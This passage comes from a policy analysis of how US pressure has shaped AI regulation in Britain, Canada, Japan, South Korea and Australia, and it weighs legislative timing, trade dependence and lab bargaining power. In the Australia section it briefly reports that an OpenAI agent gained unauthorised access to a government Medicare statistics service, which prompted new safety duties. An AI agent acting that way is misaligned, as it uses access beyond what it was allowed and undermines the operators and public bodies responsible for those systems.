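No one seems to have reported that Britain offered anything in return for the reversal. It may have given a private assurance about future legislation, but there is no evidence that it did.

The episode weakens the case for restraint. Britain had dropped its bill, renamed its institute and refused to sign the Paris declaration, and the White House still interrupted AISI's access. In the earlier inequality, this raises q, the chance of a penalty even after yielding. A defender of the policy could answer that a friendly government got its access back quickly, and that a government fighting over a testing law might have waited longer. One episode cannot settle this, but it shows that AISI's access now depends on the White House as well as the labs.

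### The clause in the cyber bill

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords. The bill updates security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in an act, is to follow consultation with industry.

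Smith thinks the clause is much broader than that and needed far more scrutiny. On this reading, the developer of an AI model used by a power company or data centre could count as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. The government could then inspect the developer, and could also make it run its own tests and penalise it for refusing. Both descriptions may be accurate, because ministers can draft wide powers for a narrow purpose and decide later how much of them to use.

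| | Shelved frontier bill | October 2026 clause, as Smith describes it | AISI's present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers whose models essential services use | Labs that agree to take part |
| What brings a company in | The size or capability of its model | The importance of its customers | An invitation |
| Testing | Compulsory for every model covered | At the government's discretion | Voluntary |
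| Penalty for refusing | Unpublished | Sanctions | None |

The clause revives part of the old bill because it could subject a foreign lab to a compulsory test. But it is built around risks to services, so it might not cover a dangerous model that no British hospital or power company uses, or an unreleased model. A month after the government tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted access to models as a gap in the law.

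Ministers also attached the powers to a bill about cyber security, the subject of Trump's own order. They may have done this to avoid provoking Washington. It was also faster, because the bill had already passed the Commons and a new one would have taken months.

### What Reynolds said

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI in a BBC interview. He had also been business secretary in 2025, when Britain negotiated its trade deal with Trump. According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, Reynolds warned that Britain could take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin also cites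 a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools.

Reynolds was worried about British companies' and hospitals' access to AI models after release, while the officials were worried about AISI's chance to examine models before release. Access before release matters more for safety.

The officials' fear has some logic, even though the bill was supposed to guarantee early access. Suppose a lab finishes a model in April and releases it in the United States in May. Under the voluntary system, AISI might examine it in April. Under a law covering models sold in Britain, the lab could instead wait until June to give AISI the model, then launch it in Britain in July. AISI would then see the model a month after hackers everywhere could use it.

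Britain could try to prevent this by requiring a test before release anywhere in the world, but that would give the lab a much stronger reason to leave. For example, a hypothetical lab might earn £1 billion a year in Britain and £40 billion worldwide, after costs, and release four models a year that each raise its earnings by 20 per cent. If testing delayed only the British launch of each model by four weeks, the lab would lose £1 billion × 0.2 × 4/52, or about £15 million, per model. That is about £62 million a year, far less than the £1 billion it would lose by leaving. If testing delayed each worldwide launch by four weeks, the lab would lose about £2.5 billion a year and would do better to leave Britain.

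Reynolds' warning is therefore plausible for a law with worldwide reach and much less so for one that covers only British sales. A law could also encourage labs to cooperate early, for example by letting a lab launch a model in Britain immediately if it had given AISI the model before its first release elsewhere.

He also said that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks vanish (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). A British law would leave most of the world's risk in place, but it could still protect people in Britain, as the country's rules on aircraft and medicines do.

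### The case for setting terms

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee accepts that most of the developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain cannot inspect those developers' offices, but it can forbid them to sell AI in Britain. The Online Safety Act already works this way. Some small foreign websites blocked British users after it took effect, but the large American platforms stayed.

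Besides a testing law, the committee wants a duty on developers to prevent harm, a power to block the deployment of dangerous models, and international agreement.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has called in the Lords for a wider law, a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" AI bill "now", according to Westminster Brief. His proposed bill would cover AI across the economy and set up a new authority. It would affect many more British businesses than a law limited to frontier labs, so domestic opposition could defeat it even if the US government were indifferent. Onwurah's committee has pressed ministers on particular incidents, and its letter is evidence that concern about the labs extends beyond Byrne's group.

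Europe's experience mostly supports Byrne. The AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, and the American labs still sell in the EU. As a warning about regulation, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7 per cent, such as data protection rules or the order in which companies launch. If stricter EU rules caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, they affected about four releases in a hundred.

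The comparison has limits, partly because a lab has more to lose by leaving the EU, which has more than six times Britain's population. The AI Act also makes developers evaluate their own models, whereas the shelved bill might have required them to give every model to a government tester before release.

### Whether anyone threatened to withdraw access

No lab or US official appears to have publicly threatened to withdraw models from Britain if it passed a frontier AI law. Reynolds did not say that anyone had, or whether he expected the labs or the US government to cut Britain off. If he meant the labs, he was describing companies' bargaining power, which a change of policy in Washington would not remove.

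Labs have threatened to leave or withheld models elsewhere. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. In 2024 Meta kept a new family of models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But Anthropic called in June 2026 for a statutory process for blocking unsafe models, so leaving Britain over a testing law would be awkward for it.

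The closest thing to an American threat was the September request, which interrupted access. The White House objected to AISI testing models before American agencies did, and a British law would probably have strengthened that objection. A statute requiring labs to share models with AISI before release could have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to break British law or defy the White House. Ministers had good reason to remember the request when Reynolds spoke ten weeks later, so his fear was reasonable even without an explicit threat.

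### How much was Washington's doing

The strongest evidence of American influence is that Labour sources admitted in February 2025 that the government was waiting for Trump. The admission embarrassed their own government, and ministers had promised the bill only three months earlier. The evidence that the bill was already in trouble is nearly as strong. It had slipped past Christmas while Biden was still president, and it still had no firm proposals in February. A different American president would have removed one reason for delay, but not the government's wish to attract AI companies.

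Later delays had more to do with domestic issues, especially copyright. Reynolds' December 2026 explanation is also somewhat suspect, because a minister who dislikes a bill may find it easier to blame foreign companies than to defend his own preference, especially since Labour had promised this one in its manifesto.

Britain's retreat took much less pressure than a change to the DMA would have. Ministers could shelve an unpublished bill by doing nothing, so D, the domestic downside of yielding, was small. Even a modest fear of Trump, or of a few American executives, could have been enough to make them shelve it.

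Ministers now hope for an international agreement. Burnham promised at Labour's 2026 conference to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to develop a "new global code", Breese reports. Byrne's committee is collecting evidence on a possible convention on AI safety. An agreement would answer Reynolds' objection that one country cannot regulate alone, because a lab could not avoid the rules by launching elsewhere first. But the US can usually block wording at the G20, so waiting for an agreement there would give it a say over British rules that it does not have over an act of Parliament. If the code is voluntary, AISI will still need the labs' permission to test their models.

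## Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia compared

In November 2026 Australia, which has less than half of Britain's population, said it would try to make independent testing compulsory, which Reynolds had argued no single country could do. South Korea already has an AI law in force, Japan has passed one without penalties, and Canada let its bill lapse. All four countries rely on American chips, models and military protection and faced the same changes in US policy, so the differences between them help to show which channels of US influence matter.

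### Canada

Canada's attempt at a general AI law ended two weeks before Trump took office. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have imposed record-keeping, transparency and monitoring duties on "high-impact" AI systems. It had been introduced in June 2022 and was stuck in committee. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. Trump had some part in Trudeau's resignation, because the finance minister had resigned in December over how to prepare for Trump's tariffs, but nobody in Washington is known to have asked Canada to drop the AI bill.

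In his last weeks as prime minister, Trudeau still supported international agreements on AI. He signed the Paris declaration that Vance refused to sign and, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

Canada's approach changed under Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025 and made Evan Solomon the country's first AI minister. In June, Solomon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. In an interview published on 23 June, he told The Logic (2025) that "Canada can't regulate alone to stifle innovation", though he did not want a "Wild West" either. Four days later, Trump broke off trade talks over the digital services tax. Canada had therefore announced its lighter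 approach to AI before the threat that made it give up the tax.

Solomon's reasoning still depended on the United States. The Canadian Press' *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025) reports that he thought Canada would not act alone if the United States and China weren't interested in governing AI. Of the four mechanisms of diffusion, this is closest to competition. Heidi Tworek, a professor of public policy, told the agency that Trump's attitude made regulation harder to pass, but also that the government cared more about innovation. Paul Samson, who heads a Canadian think tank on international governance, thought Canada was "a little bit shy" about leading internationally because of Trump and the American technology companies. If he is right, Canada was holding back in advance, but more in diplomacy than in law.

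In early June 2026 the Canadian government published a national strategy with no plans for AI-specific regulation. Michael Geist, a law professor, thought it was reasonable to abandon an EU-style act, because few countries had copied it and the EU was struggling to apply it. In *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), he was much less happy that the strategy did not require developers to disclose their training data.

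Canada is still regulating technology companies, though. Four bills touch on AI, covering chatbots and social media, privacy, and two kinds of deepfake (Osman, 2026, *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit*). One of them, C-34, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The privacy bill, C-36, includes provisions on Canadian data sovereignty and large fines, according to the law firm Miller Thomson. Four months earlier, Rubio had told American diplomats to oppose data sovereignty laws. Many of these measures are years from enforcement, since the regulator for the chatbot rules will take at least 18 months to set up after the bill passes.

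Washington switched off Fable and Mythos two days after the Canadian government introduced the chatbot bill. Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it did not "build out and diversify", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Axios reported that he blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never a good idea to have one option. He discussed where Canada gets its AI but did not connect the shut-off to how Canada regulates it. The strategy published earlier that month had already promised support for open-source models as a counterweight to a handful of closed ones, so the shut-off reinforced an existing policy.

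By November, Solomon was calling AI that "goes rogue" a real concern. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that the government had given another $50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. Canada still has no law that requires frontier labs to submit models for testing.

### Japan

In January 2025 Japan relied on voluntary guidelines for businesses that use or develop AI. In February 2024 a working group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had proposed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them and report to the government, with penalties for refusing. An expert panel advising the government preferred existing laws and voluntary measures, and published its draft report in late December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office. The proposed law had faded while Biden was still president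 and American policy was at its most favourable to safety testing.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force in September. The Act created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and requires a national plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Companies must cooperate, but the Act contains no fines or other penalties.

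Ministers presented this as a way to make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. They had reason at home to worry about falling behind, since a government survey had found that fewer than one in ten people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with more than half in China. The absence of penalties may matter less in Japan than elsewhere, because ministries there have long steered companies through guidance with no legal force. Large companies usually follow this guidance, though an American lab with a small office in Tokyo has less reason to.

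Japan was stricter with American companies on app stores than on AI. In December 2025, five months after agreeing a trade deal with Trump, it began fully enforcing a law that requires Apple and Google to allow rival app stores and payment systems on their phones. The law resembles parts of the DMA, which Washington has opposed for years. If Japan had been choosing its rules mainly to please Trump, it would more likely have dropped this law than the penalties for AI developers, which no American official is known to have objected to.

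### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, the same week that Japan's panel recommended a lighter course. The law became final on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, and took effect a year later. It has three main parts:

- Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and must label certain AI-made content.
- Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending must manage its risks and provide human oversight.
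- Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce safety risks.

Large foreign providers without an office in the country must also appoint a local representative, a duty that falls mostly on American companies.

South Korea is the clearest example of a country that depends on the United States and still regulates AI. It exports far more to the United States, relative to its economy, than Japan or Australia does, and about 28,500 American troops help defend it against a nuclear-armed neighbour. Yet it kept its AI law on schedule through a year of tariff disputes, while the EU was preparing to postpone its rules for high-risk AI.

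However, the law places little burden on companies. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year, until January 2027. The threshold for frontier models is ten times the EU AI Act's, and when the law took effect officials acknowledged that no existing model met the criteria. The US government had little reason to spend effort on a law that hardly affected American frontier labs.

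South Korean officials were already discussing the grace period in September 2025, two months before the country promised the United States that it would avoid "unnecessary barriers" in digital rules. The grace period could still be an unannounced concession, but Korean companies also wanted it. A December 2025 survey by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry body, found that 98 per cent of AI start-ups were not ready to comply.

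The US government's trade complaints about South Korea have focused less on its AI law than on a proposed law on online platforms, proposed network fees, and limits on exporting detailed map data, which Google wants for its maps. American business groups have criticised the AI law, especially its vague definitions. On 26 January 2026, four days after the AI law took effect, Trump said he would raise tariffs on South Korea from 15 to 25 per cent, but the reason he gave was that the National Assembly had not approved the trade deal.

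During the tariff talks of 2025, lawmakers in South Korea's ruling Democratic Party postponed the platform bill, citing the talks as a reason. South Korea delayed the rule that Washington had complained about but went ahead with the AI law, which Washington had mostly ignored. This fits coercion better than competition, because a government worried about investment would have been more inclined to delay the AI law as well.

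### Australia

Australia came closest to copying the EU's high-risk rules, but abandoned the attempt. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. By January 2025 ministers had not decided what to do with them. Ed Husic, the minister who proposed them, lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law.

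The Australian government dropped the proposal in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. It promised instead to "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", as quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison said it thought the lighter regulation was designed to speed up investment. Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic, presented the decision as pragmatic realism. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, objected that he had not explained how existing laws would handle risks that affect privacy, employment and national security at once.

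Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, call Australia's decision to drop its planned AI guardrails a "major reversal". There is little evidence that Washington caused it. American companies and officials had complained about Australia's plans to charge platforms for news, its quotas for local streaming content and its ban on social media for children, but they do not seem to have made any public demand about the guardrails. In October 2025 Australia had also refused to create a copyright exception that would have let AI companies train on Australian work without permission. Overseas labs badly wanted that exception, so the government was not simply doing what they asked.

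Eleven months after the plan, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists risk assessments, security controls during development and deployment, third-party evaluation of models, and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks. Developers would also have to report incidents to the government quickly. The rules would apply to companies that develop and operate frontier models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the regulator could impose significant penalties, but that the government has set no date for the legislation.

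Of the four allies, Australia has matched Washington's timing most closely, loosening its AI rules in 2025 and tightening them after June 2026. But the 2024 guardrails it dropped covered uses such as hiring, while the duties it now proposes cover developers of the most powerful models. The proposal also goes well beyond the American framework, which is voluntary and limited mainly to cyber abilities.

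The government's own explanation is an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Trump signed his order on frontier models in the same month, so the timing alone cannot separate the effects of the two events. But the agent entered an Australian government system, which gave Albanese a reason to act regardless of US policy. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also describes wider unease after several hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

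Ministers had also reversed their economic argument. In 2025 the government tried to attract investment by avoiding new rules, and in 2026 it presented new rules as a way to build trust and attract investment. Since the same goal can justify either policy, a government's wish for investment is not a very good guide to what it will do about AI.

### The four allies side by side

The export figures below are approximate. Each is the value of American goods imports from the country in 2024 as a share of that country's GDP. For Canada, this is $413 billion divided by about $2.2 trillion, or 18 per cent. The entries on defence and technology are judgements, because no source measures them the same way for all four countries.

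| | Canada | Japan | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods exports to the US as a share of GDP | 18% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Dependence on US defence | NATO and shared air defence; no hostile neighbour nearby | Very high; treaty and about 55,000 US troops | Very high; treaty and about 28,500 US troops | High; treaty and planned US submarines |
| Dependence on American cloud and models | High; one sizeable domestic lab, Cohere | High; several smaller domestic labs | High, but with strong domestic labs and cloud companies | High; no comparable domestic lab |
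| Main US demands on digital rules | End the digital services tax; change the streaming law | Few from the government; industry complaints about the smartphone law | No discrimination; no new platform law or network fees; freer export of map data | No news charge or streaming quotas; complaints about the social media ban |
| AI rules in January 2025 | Bill had just lapsed | Voluntary guidelines | Law passed but not yet in force | Mandatory guardrails proposed |
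| AI rules in December 2026 | No general law; bills on chatbots, privacy and deepfakes | Law without penalties | Law in force, fines suspended | Guardrails dropped; duties for frontier developers announced |

Neither exposure to the American market nor dependence on American troops explains the differences in AI policy among the four countries. If market exposure decided policy, Canada would have the weakest rules and Australia the strictest, with Japan and South Korea in between. Canada fits this pattern, but Australia dropped its guardrails with almost nothing at stake in trade, and South Korea kept its law with much more at stake. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops more than Canada and Australia do, yet they are the only two of the four with general AI laws, although Japan's is mild.

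Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia depend on American technology to similar degrees, so that dependence explains little of the difference in their AI policies. It might explain some details. South Korea has its own labs, such as those of Naver and LG, so losing an American model would disrupt it less than Australia. But Australia is the one proposing compulsory evaluation of frontier models, so it evidently either does not expect American labs to leave or thinks the risk is worth taking.

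None of the four countries appears to have received a public American demand to drop or delay a general AI law (see the row on American demands), yet two gave up plans for one. Explicit coercion therefore cannot explain those retreats. When Washington did make demands, governments sometimes yielded. Canada repealed its tax, and South Korean lawmakers postponed the platform bill. Geist mentions that Canada also "reset" its streaming law in June 2026, which American companies and officials had attacked, though he thought it was a bad law anyway.

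### How far each law had got

How far each government had got with AI regulation by 20 January 2025 matches what it did next better than any measure of dependence does. South Korea and the EU had already passed laws. South Korea kept its law, and the EU postponed part of its own without repealing the main duties. Japan was about to introduce a mild bill, which it later passed. Canada's bill had just died, Australia had only a consultation paper, and Britain had an unpublished plan. All three dropped their proposals.

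To repeal a law, a government needs a majority vote and has to explain itself publicly, but it can drop an unfinished proposal, as Britain did, with little political damage. If this explains the pattern, fairly weak US influence could stop a proposal but would rarely overturn a law, and Australia's announced duties will remain easy to abandon until parliament passes them.

The explanation was fitted to the cases after the fact. A government that has already passed a law also probably wanted it more than one that was still consulting. South Korea's law had wide support in the National Assembly, so it might have survived even if it had been only a bill in January 2025. Nor does the explanation show why governments retreated, since fear of Trump, domestic lobbying or a change of minister could each stop an unfinished proposal more easily than a law.

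### What four cases can and cannot show

South Korea depends heavily on the United States and still passed an AI law, so such dependence does not rule out legislation. American requests are at best a partial explanation for allies loosening their AI rules, because Canada's bill died and Japan's panel chose its approach between Trump's election and his inauguration. Officials may already have been thinking about him, but neither retreat followed an American request.

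Four cases cannot measure how strong an influence is. Suppose someone ranks the four countries by dependence and by the strictness of their AI rules. Four countries can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by luck about once in 24 tries, or 4 per cent of the time. With four possible explanations to try, as in the table, the chance that at least one of them matches perfectly by luck is

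1 − (23/24)⁴ ≈ 0.16

or roughly one in six, if the explanations are unrelated to one another. A neat pattern in this table would therefore be weak evidence, and the real pattern isn't neat.

The comparison also includes no country unaffected by the change in US policy. Every rich democracy with an AI policy trades with the United States, uses American models and knows about Mythos. If Trump made all four governments more cautious in 2025, the table would not show it, because it shows only the differences between them. Solomon's remark about not going it alone suggests there was some such common effect.

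The ranking also depends on what counts as strict. South Korea's law looks stricter than Japan's because it allows fines, but neither law yet requires frontier labs to give models to outside testers before release. The two laws may differ very little in practice on the risks that most worry Solomon and Albanese.

### Cooperation as a response

Some allies have responded to American pressure by working more closely with one another. Canada signed agreements on AI with Germany, Britain and the EU in December 2025, six months before the shut-off. Solomon called Canada's position a "sweet spot" between overregulation in the EU and the approach of the United States and China.

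The largest step came on 30 October 2026, when Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future in Montréal. Canada would become the EU's first "associate member", a status the two sides have yet to define. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists AI among the things a country must have secure access to in order to be sovereign. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promise to work together on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure" and on models and software. They criticise American sanctions on the International Criminal Court but do not mention American AI policy.

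*Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) reports that the agreement includes a commitment to work towards mutual recognition of AI safety assessments. A lab that had completed an assessment in Europe could then use it in Canada. This would help small markets most. If five governments each wanted four weeks with a new model, one after another, a lab would wait 20 weeks instead of the four needed for one shared assessment, and it might skip the smaller countries.

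Mutual recognition, however, requires each side to have rules the other can recognise. The AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models evaluate them, and Canada has no equivalent duty. Canada could accept European results informally, or it could eventually write a requirement that European assessments would satisfy. The second option would make Canadian regulation cheaper for labs and less conspicuous to Washington, since Canada would be relying on a test that labs already had to pass.

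Most of the package is still a plan, and Scott counts only three technology items that had moved past the proposal stage: the concluded talks on a digital trade agreement, a pact between competition authorities, and Canada's entry into Europe's supercomputing programme. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a network of 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories". Canadian researchers and companies will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful German supercomputer. JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips, so using it reduces Canada's reliance on American cloud companies but not on American hardware.

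Canada and Germany are also building alternatives to American labs. Cohere, a Toronto company, is merging with its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, and the Canadian government is taking a stake. The two governments are also investing in LawZero, where the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio hopes to build AI that is safe by design, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). Jäger puts their contribution at $150 million. That may produce useful research, but a single American company spends tens of billions on AI in a year.

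Reiners sees the partnership between the EU and Canada as an attempt to gain both bargaining power and alternatives. Threats are less effective against larger groups. A lab that could easily do without Canada would hesitate to leave both Canada and the EU, and Washington would find it harder to punish one member for a shared rule. Scott cautions that members would have to spend perhaps tens of billions on infrastructure and pass common standards through their own parliaments. Japan and South Korea have digital partnerships with the EU, but neither appears to have joined anything as ambitious as Canada's.

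Canada's other proposal depends on the Americans. In September 2026 Carney called for a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. Governments created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators, but it cannot compel them to act. In The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Solomon described the new body as one that would evaluate models before their release, but in November he described a forum where countries would cooperate on testing and incident reports. Such a forum could operate through meetings alone, without the inspectors and access to unreleased models that pre-release evaluation would require.

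Solomon was cautious about claiming leadership. When a reporter asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and the money for Bengio, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). By November, Carney was more bluntly calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

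The board did not yet exist, and the United States does not appear to have agreed to join. Without the United States, members could compare their tests of models already on sale and warn one another about incidents. They would still need the lab's consent, and since September probably the White House's too, to examine an American model before its release.
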